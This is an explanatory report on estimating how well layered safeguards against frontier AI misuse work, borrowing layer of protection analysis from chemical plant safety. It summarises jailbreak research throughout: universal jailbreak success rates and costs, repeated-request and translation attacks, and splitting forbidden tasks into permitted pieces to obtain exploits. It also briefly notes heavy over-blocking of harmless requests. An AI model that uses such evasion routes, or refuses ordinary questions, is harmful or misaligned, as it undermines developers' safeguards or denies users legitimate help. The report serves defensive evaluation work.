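# Crediting safeguards against frontier AI misuse as independent layers of protection

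## Protection layers and the safeguards around a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Most companies that build such models host them on their own servers, and customers send requests to the model there. A few customers will want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. To stop them, developers check who the customer is, train the model to refuse, run automatic classifiers over the text and watch accounts for suspicious patterns. Developers generally combine several layers of these safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

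The argument for combining safeguards is that their miss rates multiply if they fail independently. If three independent safeguards each miss one attack in ten, one attack in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if all three miss the same attacks, one attack in ten succeeds, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. Testing each safeguard separately does not show how much their misses overlap, so it cannot establish which case is closer to the truth.

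This strategy is usually called defence in depth. The term was originally military, and nuclear regulators use it for plants whose safety never rests on a single barrier. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* applies it to AI and describes a "layered safety stack" against misuse of the company's models in cyberattacks. The psychologist James Reason gave the idea its best-known picture, a row of slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The picture explains why a second barrier helps, but to estimate how much, an analyst also needs to know how large each barrier's weaknesses are and have some idea of whether the barriers share them.

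### How a chemical plant does the sum

Chemical plants have alarms, relief valves, automatic shutdowns and walls to contain spills, and companies had to decide whether these were enough before AI developers faced the same problem. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), published a method for deciding in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). The book reports that earlier decisions had sometimes depended on emotional appeals, or on "the loudness or persistence of an individual". Several companies had developed their own numerical methods during the 1990s, and participants at a 1997 conference in Atlanta agreed that a book should set out a common one.

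Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, takes one cause and one consequence at a time. The analyst chooses a consequence, describes a scenario that leads to it and estimates how often the initiating event occurs, which is the failure or error that sets the scenario going. Next comes a list of the layers that could stop the scenario. Each occasion on which a layer has to act is a demand, and each layer has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails to stop a demand that it ought to stop. The analyst then multiplies:

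f = F × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

F is the frequency of the initiating event, and f is the frequency of the harmful consequence with all n layers in place. If f exceeds the frequency the company has decided to tolerate, the plant needs another layer or a better one. AIChE describes the inputs as order-of-magnitude estimates made under conservative rules. The method can distinguish one in a hundred from one in a thousand, but it cannot reliably distinguish one in thirty from one in forty.

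*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British guide for fuel depots, works through an example in which overfilling a petrol tank leads to an explosion. Operators fill the tank 52 times a year. They miscalculate the free space once in 100 fills, and their later cross-checks miss one in ten of these mistakes. A dangerous fill therefore begins 52 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.052 times a year, or about once in 19 years.

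Two layers protect against an overfill. In the first, the tank's gauge sounds an alarm and an operator stops the flow. The gauge and operator together have a PFD of 0.1. In the second, a separate float switch sounds another alarm if the level rises further. The switch and its alarm fail with a probability of 0.007, and the operators fail to respond with a probability of 0.01, so this layer has a PFD of about 0.017. The overfill frequency is therefore 0.052 × 0.1 × 0.017, or roughly 0.00009 a year, which is about one overfill every 11,000 years.

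The guide then adds two rarer causes of overfilling. Because most spills kill nobody, it also multiplies by the chances that the spill goes unnoticed (0.4), that the vapour ignites (0.3), that people are nearby (0.05) and that the explosion kills between two and ten of them (0.8). These factors are called conditional modifiers in LOPA. The result is about one fatal explosion in two million years. The tolerable frequency is one in a million years, so the tank passes.

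The tank passes by a factor of two, and that margin depends on how the guide treats independence. One of the rarer causes is a faulty gauge. For that cause the guide gives the gauge's alarm no credit, because a gauge that reads low will not raise an alarm. Credit means the risk reduction that an analyst allows a layer to contribute to the final estimate. The guide also acknowledges that both layers need an operator to respond, so one major distraction across the site could defeat them together. If an analyst removed the first layer's credit for this reason, the estimate would rise to nearly five fatal explosions in a million years, and the tank would fail with the same equipment.

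Setting the tolerable frequency also takes judgement. The guide takes its figure from criteria for the risk that a whole industrial site poses to one person, and it warns that no recognised criterion exists for a single scenario. Whoever runs the analysis has to propose a figure and defend it.

### Integrity levels and the limit on ordinary controls

Engineers grade automatic safety functions, such as a sensor that closes a valve, by safety integrity level (SIL). Each level covers a tenfold band of PFD, which engineers can also express as a band of the risk reduction factor, or one divided by the PFD.

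| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The bands come from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instruments in process plants. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003) reproduces its first edition. A note in that edition applies the multiplication argument by allowing a designer to combine a SIL 2 system with a SIL 1 system where a plant needs SIL 3. The standard also requires the designer to assess whether the layers could fail from a common cause, and to show that the likelihood of this is low enough compared with the protection the plant needs.

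Under the standard, designers should avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can. Where they cannot, the standard calls for either an explicit demonstration that combines analysis with testing, or extensive operating experience and enough hardware failure data to support a SIL 4 claim.

The basic process control system, which runs a plant from day to day, gets much less credit. It can act as a protection layer, for instance by closing a valve when the level gets too high, but the 2003 edition keeps its risk reduction factor below 10 unless the owner builds the system to the full safety standard. Later practice allows a factor of up to 10 and at most two such credits in any one scenario, as Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* explains.

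The cap exists mostly because of how plants manage ordinary control systems. The final report of the British fuel storage guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, notes that plants may alter the hardware and software of these systems without the strict change control that a safety system gets. It does not let an analyst assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, even if the plant's own records show a lower rate. A good record does not justify assuming a lower rate if nobody controls later changes to the system.

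This reasoning applies fairly well to AI. A classifier may miss only one harmful request in a hundred when tested. But if engineers retrain it every few weeks, or loosen its threshold when customers complain about false alarms, it resembles the ordinary control system more than the float switch. An analyst following the plant standard's reasoning would hesitate to give it a risk reduction factor of 100 based on that test.

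### The tests for credit

Most safeguards in a plant are left out of the multiplication. To be included, a safeguard has to be an independent protection layer, which AIChE's *Independent protection layer (IPL)* defines as a device, system or action that can stop the scenario and is unaffected by the initiating event or the action of any other layer. CCPS lists seven core attributes: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note by a process safety consultancy, explains each attribute, mentions some further criteria that companies use, and warns that analysts often make mistakes when deciding which safeguards qualify. A first pass can check whether the layer is specific to the scenario, independent, dependable and auditable.

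A layer is specific if its purpose is to stop the given scenario and it can do so alone. Primatech notes that a safeguard may qualify for one scenario and not for another. The British final report adds a requirement of completeness: a layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do and then do it in time. A high-level alarm with no arrangement for a response is a component, and the analyst should count it as an improvement to some other layer. Time matters especially where people have to respond. The fuel storage guide cites the CCPS book for a PFD of 0.1 when an operator has ten minutes to act and 0.01 when there are forty. Anyone who wants credit for human reviewers of suspicious accounts would likewise have to show that somebody acts on the alert before the harm is done.

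Independence is the attribute of a protection layer whose loss is hardest to notice. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated a fuel terminal where petrol had overfilled a vapour recovery unit. *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) reports that the overfill protection ran through the same control system that operated the unit. When that system failed, it held the valves open and disabled the overfill protection. The overheating protection and emergency shutdown also relied on it, so although the unit had at least three safeguards, none protected against this failure. Analysts' simplest rule for layers that share equipment is to count the whole group as one layer.

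To be dependable, a layer must achieve its claimed PFD in actual service. The British final report treats manufacturers' figures with caution, because they may come from idealised conditions, and prefers data from the site itself or a similar operation. A classifier's score on its developer's test set deserves the same caution, because real attackers did not write the test set.

A layer is auditable if someone can check it repeatedly. Under the final report, the owner should know how the layer's performance could degrade, what to inspect and how often. Auditability also covers access security and management of change, because a test result describes the layer only as it was on the day of the test. The result may no longer apply after an unreviewed change, which in software can be as small as one line in a configuration file.

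### The safeguards a request meets

A request to a hosted model passes through several safeguards before the customer sees an answer, and others act afterwards.

- Identity and access checks take in a customer's credentials, organisation and stated purpose, and return a decision about which models and functions that customer may use.
- An input classifier, usually a smaller model that its developer has trained to recognise harmful requests, takes in the text of the request and returns a score that decides whether the request goes any further.
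- Refusal training takes place before release; it takes in examples of harmful requests with suitable replies, and produces a model that tends to decline such requests.
- An activation probe takes in the numbers inside the model while it works on the request, and returns an estimate of whether the model is dealing with a forbidden subject.
- An output classifier takes in the answer as the model writes it, often along with the conversation so far, and either lets the answer through or cuts it off.
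- Account monitoring takes in the record of many requests over days or weeks, and returns a list of accounts for software or staff to examine.
- A ban takes in a finding of abuse and returns a closed account.
- Patching takes in a newly discovered way round the safeguards, and returns a retrained model, an updated classifier or a new rule.

Access checks increasingly sort customers into tiers instead of simply admitting or rejecting them. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme, announced in May 2026, that offers biological capabilities to trusted developers who work on pandemic preparedness. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* proposes to give trusted defenders the most capable models quickly, while the company keeps its tools for monitoring and intervention. Under such a scheme, preventing misuse of the most dangerous capabilities depends more on the access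 check, because a customer who passes it may meet fewer refusals afterwards.

The tests for credit shorten the list considerably. An analyst should count monitoring and bans as one layer, because monitoring detects the misuse that a ban then stops. A probe whose score only feeds into a classifier's decision improves that classifier and should get no separate credit. Patching a weakness comes too late for the campaign that revealed it. A campaign is everything one actor does with the model in pursuit of one harmful aim, across requests, sessions and accounts. A patch can still protect against the next actor who tries the same method, and how much it helps depends on how fast the developer finds and fixes the weakness.

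Published lists of safeguards also mix measures against different dangers. OpenAI's account of its cyber safeguards lists access controls, infrastructure hardening, egress controls (limits on what can leave a system), monitoring, detection and response, threat intelligence and a programme against insider risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* also describes training that steers models away from harmful requests as part of the company's strategy. All of these may be sensible, but an insider-risk programme concerns the company's own staff and does nothing about a customer who asks the model for malware. It therefore fails the test of specificity for that scenario and cannot be counted as a layer of protection against it.

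Safeguards also differ in how much time they have to act. A classifier has only moments to stop a request, whereas monitoring can wait for a pattern to build up. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports OpenAI's finding that a successful attempt at a biological weapon would probably require repeated questions over weeks or months, which gives a developer a realistic chance to notice and intervene. This is a reason to treat the whole campaign as the demand and to ask whether each safeguard would have stopped the campaign at any point. The finding gives less reason for confidence in other domains. Someone might need only one answer to finish a piece of malware, and monitoring might then catch the account only after the damage is done.

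### An opponent, and a short record

A plant's safeguards mostly protect against accidents. An operator who miscalculates the space in a tank does not time the mistake to coincide with a broken float switch. Someone trying to misuse a model chooses the wording, language, account and moment, and can try again after a refusal.

This changes what a probability of failure means. The float switch's PFD is roughly the share of time during which the switch is out of order, and nobody at the depot can predict when that will be. A classifier that misses one harmful request in ten usually misses particular kinds of request, such as those in a rare language or in the form of a story, and it will miss much the same ones tomorrow. A patient attacker can search for these gaps, use one repeatedly and tell other people about it. The average miss rate over a test set applies to an attacker who picks requests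 at random from that set, and there is no reason to expect an attacker to do that.

Safety engineers would call a blind spot of this kind a systematic failure, meaning it is present in the design from the start rather than caused by wear. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 states that, given the state of knowledge, engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively, so its numbers do not account for them well. Systematic causes may well produce most of the failures that matter in a classifier.

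Plant engineers know about deliberate attacks. Another episode of Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* covers the part of IEC 61511 that has dealt with them since 2016. *Cybersecurity Risks to Automated Safeguards*, from the industrial safety firm exida, warns that an intruder can compromise several layers through one point of entry, although conventional risk assessments assume the layers work independently. A plant can still attribute most of its risk to broken equipment and human error and treat sabotage as an additional study, whereas an assessment of model misuse is entirely about attackers.

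Developers also have little record of past failures, while plant engineers have decades of data. CCPS maintains a database for its member companies with frequencies for common initiating events and failure probabilities for common layers, and the float switch in the petrol example gets a full test every six months. A developer may replace a model and its classifiers within a year. Failures are also harder to detect, because an overflowing tank is obvious but a person who has extracted dangerous instructions has every reason to keep quiet. Even the first term of the formula is uncertain. The depot can count its 52 fills a year, but a developer sees only the campaigns its own safeguards catch and a few that come to light in other ways.

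Failures expose errors in estimates that looked sound on paper. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a September 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, in which an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow of gas substantially exceeded the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis, and the laboratory revised the scenario and changed its protection measures. The analysis fell short even though the physics of helium and magnets is well understood and no one was trying to defeat the protection measures. AI developers cannot wait for a biological attack before correcting their estimates, so most of their figures have to come from tests.

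## Define the misuse scenario and what counts as a failure

An estimate of model misuse, like any layer of protection analysis, starts from a single scenario. The analyst writes down who is trying to misuse the model, what harm they intend and what would count as a failure of the safeguards. A safeguard's probability of failure depends on these details.

### The actor and the route to harm

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the actor matters. In July 2026 they tested frontier models for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, using jailbreaks, ways of presenting a request so that it gets past a model's safeguards. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Out of 1,000 random combinations of mostly public techniques, 63 (6%) were universal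 against the model Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks a system in order to test it, put together another 500 combinations, and 385 (77%) of those were universal against the same safeguards.

The type of harm matters too, because the cost of finding a jailbreak can differ so much between domains that an average would not describe any of them. FAR.AI's team estimated that an attacker with its tools could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $102 in chemical weapons and $206 in cyberattacks. The team found none for biological weapons and estimated that finding one, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200.

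Developers describe different attackers in their risk thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the wording of companies' thresholds for biological risk. Anthropic refers to people with undergraduate science degrees in its threshold for known weapons, while Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and does not mention expertise. Anthropic's higher threshold, for weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, gives teams with expert backing as an example. Testing a safeguard against novices provides little evidence of whether it would stop such a team.

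The AI Security Institute, a British government body, recommends in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* that developers turn each usage rule into a requirement for the safeguards and state which actors it covers. In its study of fraud, the institute ran each scenario with non-technical individuals, skilled individuals and organised groups. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* adds that developers should report on each major deployment separately, since a company may offer one model with different safeguards to different customers.

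A usable scenario might read: "A person with little biological training and a budget under $30,000 spends at least two weeks using the public version of the model to try to produce a known biological agent. The safeguards fail if the person succeeds and would not have done so without the model's help."

### Requests, campaigns and years

That scenario counts failures by campaign. An analyst could also count them by request, or by actor over a year.

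| Unit | What counts as a failure | Harm it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One harmful request gets a useful answer | Harm that adds up answer by answer, such as abusive messages |
| Campaign | An actor gets enough answers to achieve one aim | Harm that depends on finishing a project, such as a weapon or a piece of malware |
| Actor over a year | An actor succeeds in at least one campaign that year | Harm from persistent groups that start again after each setback, such as fraud rings |

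The unit has to match the frequency in the LOPA formula. If F is the number of campaigns a year, the probabilities that follow it must be probabilities per campaign. Multiplying campaigns by a miss rate per request gives a number with no meaning. (The miss rate is the share of harmful items in a test set that a safeguard lets through.)

For a campaign, the analyst must also know how many answers the actor needs. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes a measure that counts an attack as successful if any one of several attempts works from a stricter measure that requires every attempt to work. Most projects fall between the two, with malware nearer the first and biological weapons nearer the second.

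Two accurate statements about the same model can sound contradictory when they use different definitions of failure. Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, and also that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks. This is a failure if each harmful request that gets through counts, but not if only universal jailbreaks do. Definitions of "universal" also differ. Anthropic has defined the most worrying jailbreaks as those that extract detailed and accurate answers to the majority of questions in a domain. A method that does so for 60% of questions would meet that definition but not FAR.AI's, which requires 75%.

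### From a miss rate to a campaign

If each try gets through with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries gets through is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a classifier misses 0.005 of harmful requests, or one in 200, its risk reduction factor for a single request is 200. Over a campaign of 200 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.63, so the factor falls to about 1.6. For that chance to fall to 0.1, the classifier could miss only about one request in 1,900.

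Repeating a request can be enough to get a harmful answer from a model that refuses at first. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and now old model. None succeeded when sent once. When they sent each request 100 times in the same words, the strictest of their automatic judges on that test counted at least one success for half of the requests. Some of these successes may be the judge's errors, since each request gave it 100 chances to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes would report at least one success for about 40% of requests after 50 answers each.

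The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but some requests are much easier to get through than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds that on any single problem, the chance that every try fails falls exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over many problems, that chance often falls much more slowly, as a power law, because a few problems have very low success rates.

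Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They give each harmful request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With two shape parameters α and β, the share of requests that succeed at least once in N tries is roughly:

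1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When α is small, many requests almost never get through, so the attacker gains slowly from extra tries. If α is 0.4 and the average success rate is still 0.005, the full version of Feng and colleagues' model gives about a 0.40 chance of at least one success in 200 tries, while the simple formula gives 0.63. They also used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, and were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

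A universal jailbreak causes a more serious problem, because it works on every later request. Suppose the average miss rate is 0.005 because one actor in 200 has a universal jailbreak and the safeguards block everyone else completely. The chance that a campaign gets at least one answer is then 0.005, far below the 0.63 that independence predicts for 200 tries. If the harm needs ten answers, independence predicts that about one campaign in ten million would get them in 200 tries, but the true figure is still one in 200, because the actor with the jailbreak gets all ten. Assuming independence can therefore greatly overstate the risk of harms that need one answer and greatly understate the risk of harms that need many. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks scores breadth separately, partly because a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of a harmful project.

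Bans cut a campaign short. If each blocked request carries a 5% chance that the developer permanently bans the actor's account, the actor's chance of getting an answer before the ban falls from 0.63 to about 0.09. If the same person can open ten accounts one after another, the chance rises back to about 0.62. A campaign therefore has to include all of an actor's accounts, and the value of a ban depends heavily on how hard it is to return.

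### A safety case based on time

One way to avoid the conversion is to measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The one in this paper is meant to show that an AI assistant with safeguards keeps expected harm below a threshold T.

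In this scenario, the actor is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm. The argument also needs experts to establish that the assistant could raise risk above the threshold only by helping such novices along one particular route. Misuse by a team of experts would need a separate case.

Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. Its members may attempt the requests in any order, reword them freely and use anything a novice could find or buy, including black-market jailbreaks. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful it is relative to an unprotected model's answer. For each red-team member, the developer plots the requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards. Clymer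 and colleagues want the red team to be more capable than the novices, well paid for success and without shares in the developer, so that the curves are conservative.

The developer measures account bans separately because real bans would interrupt the red team's search for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. In the main evaluation, the developer only tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their score for each ban. A second red team estimates how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team cannot try. If a tester needed 40 hours and would have been banned three times, and a new account takes 20 hours to obtain, the total is 100 hours. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises the work, justifies the separation on the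 practical grounds that testing every safeguard at once is often difficult.

The patching schedule also needs adjusting for the test. In the example, the deployed system retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next update, but experts judge that a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore also patches after every three fulfilled requests.

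### From added time to added risk

The developer then has to ask whether the extra hours would put anyone off. Experts estimate a willingness-to-pay distribution, f(t), which describes how much time novices would spend on an attempt. They also estimate the chance of success after time t with no assistant, p_none(t), and with an unprotected one, p_pre(t). The safeguards shift the second curve to the right:

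p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unprotected assistant, so r requests take time r/Q. E(r) is the time needed to get those requests past the safeguards, taken from the red team's curves. With safeguards, a novice makes the same progress as without them, but later.

With a attempts a year and expected damage D per success, the risk with the safeguarded assistant is:

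R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Uplift is this risk minus the risk in a world without the assistant:

U = R_post − R_none, where R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The last integral here uses p_none, as Clymer and colleagues' definitions require, although they print p_pre. With p_pre, uplift could never be positive, because delay cannot make the safeguarded assistant more useful than the unprotected one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise define harmful uplift as the increase beyond what conventional tools allow.

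An invented example shows how the model works. Ten novices a year each spend three months on an attempt. Each month adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success without the assistant, or 0.15 expected successes a year in total. With an unprotected assistant, each month adds 2 points, or 0.6 expected successes a year. If every useful hour requires two more hours of evading safeguards, progress takes three times as long and expected successes with the assistant fall from 0.6 to 0.2 a year. The uplift is then 0.05 successes a year, compared with 0.45 without safeguards. The printed equation would give −0.4.

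The correct equation can also produce a negative number. If each useful hour requires four hours of evasion, expected successes fall to 0.12, which is 0.03 below the 0.15 expected without an assistant. Some novices might waste their time like this, but others would give up on the assistant and work without it. A cautious analyst would not let p_post fall below p_none at any point.

The model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false and argue that a developer can make all of them conservative:

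1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
2. A fixed number of attempts takes place each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt needs.
5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unprotected assistant, and simply spend longer on them.
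6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

The third is probably the hardest to defend, because one person can publish a jailbreak that helps everyone else. The fourth leaves out people who would never have tried without an assistant, although the developer could allow for them by raising the number of attempts.

### A sudden universal jailbreak

Clymer and colleagues simulate shared jailbreaks separately. Novices begin attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Attempts already under way keep their progress and continue at the speed of the unprotected assistant. With the example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold. The developer has promised to correct the deployment within one month of seeing the risk rise, by improving the safeguards or restricting access. That leaves about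 two months to notice the jailbreak.

The simulation assumes that a jailbroken assistant behaves like an unprotected one. This was originally a cautious assumption because early jailbreaks often made a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite recent evidence that this penalty disappears as models become more capable. The simulation also assumes that a novice's further progress depends only on progress so far and on which assistant is available, and that the jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts or when. The last assumption could make the three-month figure too long, since news of a working jailbreak might attract people. The published pseudo-code appears to contain an error with the opposite effect, adding the progress made before the jailbreak to a curve that already includes it, which would make risk rise too fast.

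The three-month figure comes from example settings and should not be applied to another model. It also depends on the harm taking a long time to carry out. Clymer and colleagues warn that a one-month response is too slow if a universal jailbreak could let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and leave such threats as an open problem.

### Failure probability and added time

Failure probability is a suitable measure for a safeguard that makes one decision the actor cannot easily appeal, such as an identity check with a lasting refusal. If people can keep attacking a safeguard until something works, added time is more suitable, because the probability of failure approaches 1 with unlimited attempts and the safeguard's benefit is the delay it causes.

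The failure probabilities of two safeguards can be multiplied if both refer to the same demand and the second is the probability of failure *given that the first has failed*. The delays they add can be summed if the actor faces them one after the other and getting past one doesn't shorten the other. An actor who looks for a jailbreak while waiting for a new account is delayed only by the longer of the two. A jailbreak that also hides the activity from account monitoring removes the delay from bans.

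Adding delay times therefore also requires an assumption about independence, even when the averages are right. Suppose each of two safeguards delays half of all actors by one day and the other half by 99 days, and everyone gives up after ten days. The average total delay is 100 days whether or not the same people are quick at both. If speed at one safeguard is unrelated to speed at the other, a quarter of actors get past both in time. If the same people are quick at both, half do. The risk comes from these quick actors, and the average delay may not show how many there are.

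To turn time into a failure probability, an analyst needs the distribution of how much time actors are willing to spend. In the invented example above, safeguards reduced uplift from 0.45 to 0.05 successes a year, so about 11% of the added risk remained. That figure applies to the whole set of safeguards and to actors with that much patience. Actors' budgets matter in a similar way. FAR.AI's lower bound for the cost of a biological jailbreak is $14,200, and Clymer and colleagues' novice may have almost $30,000.

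### Mistakes at this step

- **A request figure stands in for a campaign figure.** The report gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the safeguards blocked, then applies it to a number of attackers or campaigns. It never mentions how many tries each attacker gets.
- **The analyst applies the formula and stops.** The miss rate appears with an exponent, but nothing in the estimate would change if someone found a universal jailbreak or the developer stopped banning accounts.
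- **The test counts anything except a refusal as harmful help.** Attack success then depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues found that translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96% of the time by keyword matching and 2.7% of the time under a judge that looked for specific, convincing answers. In one set of 50 responses, 31 merely translated the request back into English.
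- **A comparison relies on single tries.** Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking with no stated number of tries may not hold against a patient attacker.
- **The baseline is out of date.** Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. In December 2021 that would have given attackers something new, but every scanner can now detect the flaw, so the gain is zero. An uplift estimate that does not date its comparison tools may have the same problem.
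- **Bans count twice.** The red team's hours already include time for replacing accounts, and the analyst then multiplies by a separate failure probability for bans. The same ban evaluation appears in both places.

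## Measure what a classifier stops

A classifier is the easiest safeguard to measure, because an analyst can run it over thousands of harmful requests and count the ones it lets through. The result is a miss rate for single requests, which the analyst still has to convert into a figure for a campaign. The measurement has four steps:

1. Choose a set of harmful requests that matches the scenario. It should cover the route to harm and include disguises that the actor could find or buy. The developer should not have trained the classifier on any of it.
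2. Fix the threshold. A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the developer blocks those that score above the threshold. The analyst picks the threshold at which the classifier blocks a tolerable share of ordinary traffic, such as one conversation in 1,000.
3. Run the classifier over the harmful set at that threshold and count the misses.
4. Put an interval around the count, because another set of the same size would have given a somewhat different number.

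### What counts as a miss

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested classifiers against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One test set held about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all by people whose attempts had never gone into the training data. An activation probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of these attacks succeed. The test counted an attack as stopped if the safeguard flagged the answer at any point. The paper acknowledges that this may understate the success rate, since a user might have read something useful before the flag.

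A classifier's miss rate should be calculated only over the attempts that the model would otherwise have answered. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that a model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. Fewer than 5% of all attempts got through, but the model alone would have answered 86%, so the classifiers' own miss rate could be as high as 5/86, or 5.8%. An analyst who uses 5% and then multiplies by a separate figure for the model's refusals counts those refusals twice.

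Analysts should also test the classifier as deployed. In an earlier round of the same project, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a fault in the surrounding software that let participants receive up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer.

A classifier can judge every request correctly and still fail to stop a campaign. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known software exploits. In ten sessions, the testers split a task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, each time with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. Scoring each request separately would show no misses in any of the ten sessions.

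### The price of a low miss rate

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. A miss rate therefore means little without the refusal rate at the same threshold, since a classifier that blocks everything never misses. Cunningham and colleagues generally set their thresholds to block 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. On Anthropic's traffic, systems with classifiers set this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073%, so a public dataset gives only a rough idea of how often customers will be refused.

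Anthropic chose a much more cautious setting for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately blocks some requests it believes are harmless, as a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says this affects under 5% of sessions on average. The setting caught even the question "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

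Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic says the new model's safeguards are just as robust.

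Refusals can fall because a classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because the developer has loosened it. Only a miss rate measured at the new setting can show which happened. The August announcement says the retrained classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content but gives no miss rate.

A very high block rate can also apply to only a narrow range of attacks. After researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags routine coding work more often. That rate covers one known technique that the classifier was trained to block, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

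### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a classifier misses k of n harmful requests. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, asks which true miss rates are compatible with that count. Its upper limit p is the rate at which k or fewer misses would occur only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing from i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i requests out of n. The lower limit is the rate at which k *or more* misses would occur 2.5% of the time, and the two limits form a 95% interval. For three misses in 300 requests, the observed rate is 1% and the interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

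With no misses, the lower limit is zero and an analyst usually puts the whole 5% on the upper side. The equation then reduces to:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a classifier misses nothing in 300 independent trials, its miss rate is probably below about 1%. Showing a much lower rate would take many more trials.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
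|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
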